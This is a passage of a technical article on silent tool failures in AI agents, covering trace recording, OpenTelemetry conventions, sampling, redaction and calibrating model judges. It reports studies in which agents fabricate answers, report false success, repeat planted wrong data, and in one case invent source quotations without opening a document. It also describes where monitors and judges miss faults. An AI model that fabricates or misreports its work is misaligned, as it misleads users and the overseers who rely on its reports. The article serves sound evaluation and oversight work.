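To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the end state of each faulted run with that of a clean run by the same model and calculated the share of the clean run's data fields that had the same value in both. A run counted as recovered only if every field matched. Two clean runs of the same task matched completely only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the faulted runs. The missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the rate of complete matches, to 39.9%.

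Runs with a wrong value matched the correct end state 60.4% of the time, nearly the same rate as runs with no fault. This is not very reassuring, because in many tasks the agent only reads the value and passes it to the user, so the end state is correct even though the user is misinformed.

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered one such prompt and two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other prompts or models might give different results.

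The study also found, surprisingly, that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models without a reasoning phase. This appears to contradict the benefit of reasoning in the previous experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Kraishan's judge worked from what the agent wrote after the tool response, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The judge was moderately reliable, matching a human's labels in 85.9% of 92 trials, with a κ of 0.69. A finer scheme, which tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, reached a κ of only 0.47, and Kraishan dropped it.

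### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old. Larger and newer models do better on some faults but still often pass on wrong data.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each gave the planted answer about half the time. This is partly reasonable, because an agent searches the web to learn things its model doesn't know. But the models also switched to the planted answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

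In a calculation task from the same study, two Qwen models with readable reasoning often gave the user a corrupted result. In 88% to 96% of those cases their reasoning had mentioned a conflict, and in 64% to 73% it had contained the correct value. Across the 14 models in the main search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of answers that repeated corrupted data warned the user. So an agent that doesn't retry may still have noticed the fault, and a grader that reads its reasoning could catch some cases that aren't apparent from the final message.

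Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, injected explicit and silent faults into tasks that sometimes had alternative tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no faults were injected, 49% with a temporary explicit fault, and about 6% with a silent fault, whether temporary or permanent. A longer prompt that warned of tool failures and instructed the agent to check whether data was coherent raised its success under silent faults to between 25% and 28%. The same prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under temporary silent faults from 7% to 43%. The original prompt partly explains the low success rates before this change, because it instructed agents to take every fact from a tool and never substitute their own knowledge.

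These gains seem to conflict with the results for partial data and altered values, where prompts did not help. The difference probably arises because many of the silent faults in Zhu, Ma and colleagues' benchmark are self-contradictory or physically impossible, so an agent that is looking for faults can recognize them, while a list missing two items looks normal. A warning is still easy to add, but developers often leave it out. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined the built-in prompts of nine production frameworks and found none with instructions for handling an error or an unusable result.

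*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. One fault it introduces blocks a change to an airline reservation while the tool still reports success. An agent can detect this by rereading the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, though in one run it still reported that the change had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Terra reread it in time in 2 of 25 runs and reported success in all 25. Claude Sonnet 5 reread it in time in 4% of its runs.

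Another fault they tested moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight, with both dates in the same response. All five models used the impossible date in all 149 runs. This makes it less likely that a better model would notice `item_count: 4` above a list of two items. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later, so current rates may be lower.

### Where real tools lose information

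Injected faults show how agents react, but not how often or where faults occur in real tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such faults in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A request in ToolUniverse passes from the agent through a wrapper and then a service's API (its interface for other programs) to a database.

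The researchers had a model compare each tool's documentation, website, API and wrapper and list places where information might go missing. They turned each suspicion into ordinary scientific questions for an agent, without telling it to look for a fault. If the first question exposed the suspected problem, they ran four more. Two of the researchers then repeated the checks by hand for 15 databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases.

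| Where the information was lost | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | A peptide database shows predicted antimicrobial activity on its website but omits it from API responses |
| Wrapper | 25 | The API returns quality scores for a genome, and the wrapper drops them |
| Database or agent, or unclear | 14 | An agent read a score of 500 as a raw count |

The score in the last example is $-10\log_{10}(q)$, where *q* is a measure of statistical significance, so 500 means $q = 10^{-50}$. The agent received all the data in that case but misunderstood it. Such misunderstandings were uncommon, perhaps because most questions needed only one tool. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent generally told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that a result might be cut short.

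The researchers chose these 15 resources because their documentation already suggested problems, and each test targeted a suspected fault, so the 46% figure doesn't show how often scientific tool calls fail silently in general. The division between API and wrapper faults is also rough. The paper counts one missing function of KEGG, a biology database, as a wrapper fault, although it reports that the API doesn't offer the function either. Still, most of the confirmed losses happened before the data reached the agent.

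A harness can drop a field simply because of where it appears in a tool's response. The harness in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* kept only the first 6,000 characters of each response, so a field near the end reached the model in short responses but was cut from long ones. An earlier field in the same truncated responses reached the model 99.3% of the time. A developer who tests only with short responses, such as a three-item order, would never see the fault. Truncating by rows instead of characters preserved every field at every size.

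Agents also don't ask for the rest of a truncated response. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) searched the session logs of coding agents for such requests and found none. If other agents behave similarly, the refund agent would probably have stopped at two items even if `get_order` had returned a link to the next page.

### Checking the answer against the tool's output

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to reduce fabrication, using a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to advise the agent during the run once an error has appeared. A final check then examines the answer in up to four stages, the first three of which are ordinary code, but the half refund would pass all four.

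| Stage | What it does | The half refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Objects if none of the answer's main values appears in any tool response | The email says "full refund" and gives no amount to check |
| Restatement | If the answer has no checkable value, asks the agent to state its result | The agent replies that it refunded $60 |
| Recomputation | Recalculates a sum, average or count from the rows retrieved | $20 + $40 = $60, so the total is correct |
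| Drift | Asks a model whether the answer addresses a different question | The customer asked for a refund, and the answer concerns that refund |

Totals are recomputed before the grounding check can reject an answer, because the check would otherwise reject a correct total just because no tool had returned that number. After an objection, the run continues and the agent can revise its answer once.

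The check uses code because a model asked to do the same job had no way to verify its judgments. In an early version, the model was asked whether each answer was fabricated, but it judged whether the answer was correct. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift stage, fabrication was 13.4% and correct recovery was 54.7%. These gains can't all be credited to the four stages, because the stronger model also reviewed the agent's work an average of 6.4 times per run and could send corrections after up to five of those reviews. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct recovery also fell, by 5.7 points.

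The monitor helped much less on partial data. Fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, and was 40.7% without the drift stage. The monitor never acted in 224 of these 324 runs, because it acts only after an error and there wasn't one. Even when it does act, the arithmetic is correct and the values did come from a tool.

Comparing the number of rows with `item_count` would still stop the half refund. This check works where recomputation fails because `item_count` includes the missing rows, while recomputation uses only the rows that were returned.

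### Evidence that the fault did not alter

He et al. define what evidence can refute a tool's claim. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the tool's response and concern the same item in the same state. It must also rest on information that the fault did not alter, and be enough to contradict the claim given what the agent already knows. The shop's average refund is about other orders, so it can't refute a claim about this one. The sum of the two returned prices can't refute the claim either, because the fault determined which prices were returned.

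By this definition, `item_count` can serve as evidence even though it arrived in the same response, because the new paging code shortened the list but didn't change the header. Values from separate messages aren't necessarily independent, since the same fault can affect both. If the shop added a `get_total` tool that used the same paging code, the agent could call both tools and get $60 twice. The card processor's record of the original $120 charge would be a much better comparison, because it doesn't pass through that code.

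In one experiment, *SSCBench* tested a second source that shared the fault by altering the reservation record to agree with the false success message. Rereading the record then appeared to confirm the message, and the number of runs in which agents relied on the message rose from 47 of 56 to all 56.

Checking a response's format is no substitute for checking its data against an independent source. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) replaced a payment identifier with another one in a valid format and measured how unexpected the response was to a small model, Qwen3-8B. The false response looked normal when judged by its format alone. When the model also had the preceding conversation, the response became more unexpected in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had appeared earlier, and in none of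 the six where the agent hadn't yet looked up the customer. An earlier response can therefore serve as the independent source, but only if the agent has already requested it.

Having the harness check each update is safer than relying on the agent to do it. In the airline experiment, agents relied on the false success in 76 of 115 runs, and in all 115 when a cue that prompted them to reread the reservation was removed. A harness that reads the reservation back after every update and compares it with the requested change would give Terra the same protection that Luna got from its own checks.

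## What to record in a trace

The team has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong, because if they run the request again later, the model may act differently and the order may have changed. By default, recording software usually keeps the tool's name, how long the call took and whether it failed, but often not the response. For the half refund, those three fields all look normal. The mismatch between `item_count: 4` and a list of two items is easy to spot, but only if the response from `get_order` was saved.

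### The half refund as a tree of spans

The spans in a trace form a tree. The top span covers the whole run, and below it is one span for each model call and each tool call. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's spans go below the span that started it, so a reviewer can follow the work from one agent to the other. Here is the refund run again, with invented times, costs and version numbers.

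```
invoke_agent refund_agent      10.9 s  $0.02  harness 3.2, prompt 14
├─ chat                         1.8 s         requests get_order
├─ execute_tool get_order       0.2 s  ok     get_order 2.7
│    arguments:     order 5531
│    raw response:  item_count: 4, items: $20, $40   <== THE FAULT
│    after wrapper: unchanged
├─ chat                         1.6 s         requests get_policy
├─ execute_tool get_policy      0.1 s  ok
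├─ chat                         2.4 s         requests issue_refund
├─ execute_tool issue_refund    0.9 s  ok
│    arguments:     order 5531, $60
├─ chat                         2.0 s         requests send_email
├─ execute_tool send_email      0.4 s  ok
└─ chat                         1.3 s         final message
```

Without the marked field, this would look like a correct refund of $60.

The tree above is shortened. A full trace needs these fields:

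| Field | Span | Use in the half refund |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input: system prompt, history and tool descriptions | Model call | Shows whether the model received the count and how many items came with it |
| Output, including any requested tool call | Model call | Shows whether the model mentioned the mismatch |
| Tool name and arguments | Tool call | Rules out a request for the wrong order |
| Raw response, before the wrapper changes it | Tool call | Shows that the tool itself sent two items |
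| Response after the wrapper | Tool call | Shows that the wrapper lost nothing |
| Status and any error text | Both | None, since every call succeeded |
| Start time and duration | Both | Places the run after the change to `get_order` |
| Tokens and cost | Model call | None, though a loop would show up here |
| Versions of the model, prompt, harness and tool | Whole run and tool call | Shows whether the mismatch began with `get_order` 2.7 |

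### Recording the same data at several points

Saving a tool's response twice, and then again as part of the next prompt, helps locate lost data. Order data passes through several pieces of software on its way to the model, and any of them can lose half of it. The next table gives the number of items present at each point for five faults, each of which could end in a $60 refund.

| Layer with the fault | Order records | Raw response | After the wrapper | Model's prompt |
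|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool (the half refund) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harness, in the wrapper | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Harness, in context management | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A reviewer with all four counts can find the faulty layer by looking for the first drop from 4 to 2. With only the prompt, the first four rows look identical. Telling them apart matters in practice because Singh and colleagues traced losses to both APIs and wrappers. If the order records are wrong, the reviewer needs an outside source, such as the card processor's record.

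No single recording point covers every column. A popular choice is a gateway, a program that relays traffic between the harness and the model. It records each prompt exactly, but it receives a tool's response only after the wrapper and context management have processed it. Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells such a gateway, still warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway doesn't produce a complete agent trace, because local tool work never passes through it. To save the raw response, the harness has to log each tool call at dispatch, the point where it makes the call.

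### How much the inputs help in finding a fault

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured what reviewers lose when a trace is incomplete. They recorded 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a coordinator that directs a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. The 220 failed runs make up a benchmark called TraceElephant. Three people experienced in debugging such systems marked the decisive step in each failed run and the component responsible for it, such as a planner or a web-browsing agent.

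The researchers then asked an agent built on GPT-4o to find the same step and component. The agent could look up any step in the trace, but in some conditions the researchers had removed the inputs to each step, the metadata, or both. The metadata consisted of the task, the configured prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| Trace provided | Component correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
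| Full | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Removing the inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy at finding the faulty step. Outputs show the order in which components acted but not the information each one had at the time. In the refund run, an output-only trace contains a request to pay $60, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the model had received two prices or four.

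The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, which is a relative gain from 0.17 to 0.30 in identifying the faulty step. Even with a full trace and either the correct answer or the test results, the GPT-4o agent failed to identify that step in 70% of cases. Without the answer or test results, its accuracy fell to 0.26. A current model would probably find more of the faulty steps than GPT-4o did, but it might also guess better from a partial trace, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

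There is also evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that records only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from those outputs. They adapted one of the ambiguous cases as an example and reran the original system to recover its missing inputs, which largely cleared up the ambiguity.

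### What a log of tool calls can and cannot catch

A log of tool calls kept at dispatch is useful even when an agent's answers look correct. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values such as supply voltages from the datasheets of electronic components. During development, a Qwen model passed the accuracy check on every question without opening a datasheet, and it made up source text to go with its answers. Only the log showed that the agent had made no tool calls. The cause was a harness setting that required answers in a fixed format. The software serving Qwen enforced that format from the first token, so the model could never begin a tool call.

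The correct values probably came from the prompt. A later code review found that the prompt had accidentally contained the answers during this period. When the researchers tested a newer Qwen model with a clean prompt and no documents, it answered 5 of 25 questions, all incorrectly.

Ye and Lin wrote two rules that use the log to check runs whose answers are correct. One flags a run that never opened the document. The other flags a run that opened it but never used full-text search or table extraction, the tools an agent would need for a second look. To test the rules, they planted 50 silent failures in runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rules flagged all 50, while checking answer accuracy flagged none.

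The test's design guaranteed both results. The researchers withheld the tools for opening and navigating the document in 25 runs, and the search and table tools in the other 25. They then replaced each run's answer with one that had already passed the accuracy check. The check was therefore certain to pass every run, and the rule that looks for missing calls was certain to flag every run, because the agent couldn't make those calls. The paper acknowledges that its recall, the share of planted faults found, holds by construction.

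The absence of false alarms is more informative, because the rules could have raised some. They flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. But those runs repeat the same 25 questions, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per question. The second rule is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only one call to the search or table tools and ordinary runs averaged five.

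The rules can't detect corrupted tool results if the agent makes all the required calls. In 100 runs of Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents made those calls but got corrupted results. Every tool returned empty content in 50 of the runs, and in the other 50 the tools returned pages from the datasheet of an unrelated motor driver. The agents declined to answer in 92 runs and gave wrong answers in the other 8. Six of those answers accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet.

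The half refund is a fault of this kind. The agent called `get_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, as it should have, so a log of which tools ran would show no fault. The fault shows only in the content of the response. Content also helped in the datasheet experiment. In 11 of the runs with the wrong datasheet, the agents had left a quotation, and none of the 11 quotations appeared in the datasheet they were supposed to be reading.

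The rules have not yet caught anything in live use. Infineon's engineers have run 126 extraction jobs, but the log covers only 17 of them, and the rules could have fired in only 14. A person found both of the silent failures in the paper by reading a trace. One was the Qwen fault. The other was a recording fault, in which a gateway discarded GPT-5.1's reasoning and left that field of the trace empty without any error. A team can guard against this by regularly running a known task and checking that the trace contains every expected field.

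The study also gives a good reason to record tool versions. After an update to the document tools, GPT-5.1 made more navigation calls on 10 of the 11 comparable questions, while Claude's behavior hardly changed. Someone comparing call counts without knowing about the update could have concluded that GPT-5.1 had become less efficient. Recording the model's name isn't always enough either. Partway through the study, a change to the server hosting Qwen broke its tool calls, although the model was the same and every request still returned HTTP 200.

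### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to spans and their fields, so that a trace from one company's harness makes sense in another company's viewer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agents. In the versions from April 2026, these are the main spans for a run:

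| Span | Covers | Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if a developer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent name and version, model requested, model that responded, token counts | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat`, or a similar name | One model call | Provider, both model names, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |
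| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name and description, call identifier, type of any error | Arguments and result |

OpenTelemetry also defines spans for creating an agent and for retrieving documents. It later added a span for a workflow and separated agents that run on a remote service from those that run inside the application.

The last column of the table matters most for silent failures. Under the conventions, recording software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and likely to contain sensitive information. With these defaults, the trace of the half refund would have all the right branches but neither `item_count: 4` nor the $60, so it would not reveal the fault.

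Even with all the optional fields switched on, the tool span has no standard field for the tool's version or for a second copy of the result from before the wrapper handled it. Its one result field is meant for calls that succeeded. Developers can add their own fields, and Wang advises keeping the standard ones next to them so that general-purpose viewers still work.

The conventions are also unfinished. Their official status is "Development", and the names still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including one that renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Recording software written for release 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until someone opts in to the new ones, so a search for the new name can silently miss agents that still use the old one. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to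 their own repository, and its *Moved* page now redirects readers there. Wang checked the new repository on August 21, 2026, and found the same "Development" label and no official release.

Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its Claude platform in OpenTelemetry's format. OpenTelemetry has also been testing agents that write the recording code for new frameworks. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a process in which a program called Weaver checks the telemetry and engineers review the code. A team can reasonably use the conventions now if it notes which version each agent follows and tests its searches after every update.

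### Storage

Exact inputs take up a lot of space because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a run makes *n* model calls and the conversation grows by *m* tokens before each one. Saving every prompt in full then takes

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n} km = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}
$$

tokens. Runs of Magentic-One in TraceElephant averaged about 29 model calls. If each added 2,000 tokens, the saved prompts would come to 870,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 58,000.

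The harness can avoid this by saving each message once and storing, for each model call, an ordered list of the messages in its prompt. If context management shortens or summarizes a message, the harness saves the new version as a separate message. A reviewer can then rebuild any prompt exactly, and the trace in this example shrinks to roughly a fifteenth of its size.

### Sampling

Many teams also reduce storage by sampling, or keeping only some traces. A common rule is to keep every failure and a random share of the rest, which means waiting until a run ends to decide whether to keep its trace. OpenTelemetry lists fields that software should supply at the start of a model call to help with sampling, such as the provider and model name, but none of them can show whether the run will fail.

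The larger problem is that a silent failure looks like a success, so it is sampled with the successful runs. If the refund shop kept traces for 5% of its apparently successful runs, there would have to be 59 half refunds before it had a 95% chance of keeping the trace of even one. When a customer complains about a particular refund, the trace will most likely be gone. The shop would do better to keep every trace for a few weeks, while complaints are still coming in, and then delete most of them.

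Checks that take little compute should run on every trace before the shop deletes any data. Comparing `item_count` with the length of the list would move each half refund into the group that the shop keeps in full. The harness could also save the two counts as separate fields. They take up almost no space and reveal nothing about the customer, so the shop could keep them for every run long after deleting the response.

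Each saved trace should record the probability that the software would keep it, or later estimates will be wrong. Suppose 10,000 runs include 100 known failures. The team keeps all 100, plus a random 495 of the other 9,900 runs. Reviewers find 10 silent failures among the 495, which suggests about 200 among the 9,900, so the estimated failure rate is 3%. Dividing the 110 failures found by the 595 saved traces would give 18%.

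### Personal data and redaction

A useful trace of a refund contains the customer's name, email address and purchases, and perhaps a complaint about a medical product. It may also contain passwords or access keys that a tool returned by mistake. People without access to the order database can often read traces, so saving everything in them can expose customer data that the database protected.

OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for recording content. The default is to record none. Developers can instead put content directly on the spans, which best suits testing or a system whose storage meets the privacy rules. They can also store it separately and put only a reference on the span, which the project recommends for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage lets many developers view the tree of spans while only a few can open the customer's messages. The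 conventions also allow code inside the agent's process to edit content before it is recorded on the span, which is a good place to remove card numbers and keys.

Redaction can easily remove evidence along with the sensitive data. If the software blanks out every number in a tool response, `item_count: 4` disappears along with the card details. If it replaces every customer identifier with the same placeholder, a reviewer can't see that the agent paid the wrong person. It is usually better to replace each customer's identifier with a code that stays the same throughout the trace. The code should depend on a secret key, because anyone can reverse an ordinary hash of a short customer number by hashing every possible number.

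Chen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by running only public benchmark tasks. They still filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers automatically, and then inspected every released trace by hand. A team with thousands of runs a day can't check every trace by hand, so it has to rely on automatic filters and short retention periods.

### Delivery without delaying the agent

Recording a trace shouldn't slow or stop the agent. An article from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends that tools never wait for the tracing service to respond. The software holds finished spans in memory, sends them in batches, and sends any that remain when it shuts down. If the tracing service is unreachable, the team loses some records, but the agent can still issue refunds.

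The weakness of this design is that a sudden crash destroys the spans still in memory, which may well include the ones that would explain the crash. Lost spans can also cause errors in automatic checks. If the span for opening the document were lost, Ye and Lin's first rule would flag the run as never having opened it. Numbering the spans within each run lets a reviewer tell whether the agent skipped a call or the recorder lost its span.

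Payments probably need stricter recording. The CNCF article recommends a separate append-only log of every tool call, with sensitive output removed before it is logged. For `issue_refund`, the shop could write the log entry before it sends the money. This would delay the refund by a few milliseconds, but every payment would have an entry.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

EU law will require logs for some agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may pose a risk and monitor how it works after it goes on sale. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data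 protection, provides otherwise.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The refund agent would probably not be high-risk. The Act's list covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. An agent that did one of these jobs would need logs, but the Act doesn't specify which fields they must contain, except for certain biometric systems. An operator could arguably comply by logging events without the tool responses, and then be unable to explain a wrong decision.

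Sampling is harder to reconcile with the Act, since deleting 95% of the traces within a few weeks could breach the six-month minimum. A cautious operator would keep a small event log of every run for at least six months, including counts such as the number of items stated and returned, and sample only the full prompts and responses. Data protection law, however, allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. This is another reason to store the content separately from the spans, with its own deletion date.

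## Human reviewers and model judges

Someone has to find out that `get_order` can return half an order before anyone can write a check for it. People usually find such faults by reading traces, and automatic checks then look for them in the runs nobody reads. Some checks are plain code, but others need a model judge. The judge makes mistakes, so the team has to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers.

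### Reading traces and sorting the failures

A reviewer should draw a random sample of all runs to see how common each failure is, and a second sample of suspicious runs to find more examples of rare failures. Suspicious runs include those with many retries, an unusually small refund or a customer who soon wrote again. Because the second sample isn't random, the reviewer can't use it to judge how common a failure is.

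For each trace, the reviewer writes a short note about the first thing that went wrong. For the half refund, the note would be "header states four items, list has two". The low payment and the misleading email both followed from the short list, so noting them too would count one fault three times. The reviewer then groups similar notes into categories and counts the notes in each. Here are invented results from 200 random refund traces, with the check the team might write for each category.

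| Category | Example note | Runs | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | "Thanks the customer three times" | 12 | None |
| Unsupported promise | "Promises the money tomorrow, policy says five days" | 9 | Model judge |
| Policy not read | "Paid before calling `get_policy`" | 4 | Code |
| Incomplete order | "Header states four items, list has two" | 1 | Code |

Whether a category needs a check depends on how much harm the error does as well as how often it occurs. The incomplete order turned up only once, but that error costs a customer money every time it happens, while the repetitive wording does almost no harm.

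*Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) provides instructions that let a coding agent help with this work, for instance by building a page for reading traces, picking a varied sample and organizing the reviewer's notes. Husain and Shankar complain that evaluation tools push teams toward generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge scored each test conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling an allergy, had no matching criterion. The judge still detected some of these problems. Its free-text comments on 220 conversations include 114 about the cart or the confirmation step,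 but it recorded 113 of those under brand voice.

None of the comments blocked anything, because the gate that passed or failed each conversation didn't use the judge's scores. It checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed assertions. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 defects in them. This mostly reflects the missing connection between the judge and the gate, though Zhang and colleagues count it as the judge catching none of the 23. They also sorted the 114 comments by keyword without checking them, so nobody knows how many were right.

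Human readers miss defects too. In the same study, two annotators read 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 of them while the other found defects in 9. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Having two people read at least part of the sample is therefore worthwhile.

### How many traces to read

If a fraction *f* of runs fail in a particular way, the probability that *n* random traces include at least one of them is

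$$
1-(1-f)^n
$$

For a failure in 0.5% of runs, 200 traces give a probability of 63%. Reaching 95% takes 598 traces.

| Share of runs that fail this way | Traces for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The numbers in the second column are close to 3/*f*. The same approximation works in reverse, so if 200 random traces contain no failures of a given kind, the true rate of that kind of failure could still be as high as about 1.5%.

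One example can reveal a failure, but it isn't enough to test a check for that failure. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of traces, a reviewer would have to read about 4,000 randomly chosen traces to find 20 examples, so most examples have to come from the suspicious sample.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to choose those runs to find false successes, in which the agent says it has finished but the environment shows that it failed. For the same amount of human reading, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best model judge. On τ²-bench, the classifier scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and no judge scored above 0.65. A team can't start with a classifier because it needs labeled runs to learn from, but labels from earlier human reading could train one.

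### Choosing between code and a judge

Anthropic and Jarmak both recommend using code for any check that code can settle. Code can compare `item_count` with the length of the list, or check that `get_policy` ran before `issue_refund`. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time. A model judge is useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a promise in an email agrees with the policy.

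Code checks can still be wrong. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that generated code checks matched human judgments on 84% of 400 runs. The disagreements came mainly from data the checks couldn't read, requirements they didn't cover and mismatched field names.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared eight rules written in code with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as a judge on a simulated refund desk. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one fault each, such as a refund paid without the eligibility check. In one setup, the judge was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In the other, it was given every step and had to check each one.

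| Runs | Flagged by code | Flagged by the judge with the reply only | Flagged by the judge with every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a fault that left the reply unchanged | 150 | 109 | 200 |
| 50 that stopped early | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| 100 correct runs | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The judge detected none of the faults in the first row, even though it flagged 109 runs, more than half. It received exactly the same text for those runs as for the correct runs they were copied from, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. The only way to notice this is to run the judge on the correct versions too. A smaller model in the same study flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it would look excellent in a test that used only faulty runs.

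The judge that was shown every step did far better, but it rarely compared the reply with the evidence. One reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription that no tool response mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Eight of the nine invented promises it caught were the same sentence about a voucher. A separate judge that only compared the reply with the tool responses might do better, though Mohammadi did not test one.

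Testing on planted faults can also make a judge look better than it is. When Mohammadi let a model run the refund desk itself, 13 of 60 runs stopped too early, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. It had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. Thirteen runs is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that a team should calibrate its judge on real failures.

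### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, the team compares its verdicts with those of human reviewers and revises the judge's instructions until the verdicts match closely enough. This requires reviewers who agree with one another. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time, and no judge can match labels that inconsistent. Jarmak recommends that experts label the same runs independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criterion and try again on new runs.

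The team should split the labeled runs into two sets, one for tuning the judge's prompt, examples and threshold, and the other for the final test. All runs of the same task should go in the same set, because otherwise the judge's prompt may contain a near copy of a test case.

The test set also needs enough failures. In Jarmak's example, 2% of runs are clear defects, so a random set of 100 contains about two. If the judge missed one of them, its measured detection rate would fall by 50 percentage points. A set with 40 defects gives a much steadier figure, but the team must then reweight any overall score to match real traffic.

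Anthropic advises giving each judge a single criterion. Studies that grade narrow points separately report high agreement with people. Agreement was 95.7% in *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, and κ was 0.84 to 0.92 in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026). These results don't prove that separating the criteria helps, because narrow questions may be easier. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AgentJudgeBench*. They replaced a free-form verdict with separate scores for four criteria, and one judge's agreement with the reference rose by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a different judge and agent, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks and fell slightly on hard ones.

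A judge should also be able to answer "unknown" when the trace doesn't contain enough information. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate software through the screen. On one set of phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts were right, compared with 78.4% for an ordinary judge that had to decide every run. Abstaining accounts for less than half of that difference, since the verifier also inspects the app and was right on 90.5% of all runs. A person still has to read the 18% of runs left undecided, or at least a sample of them.

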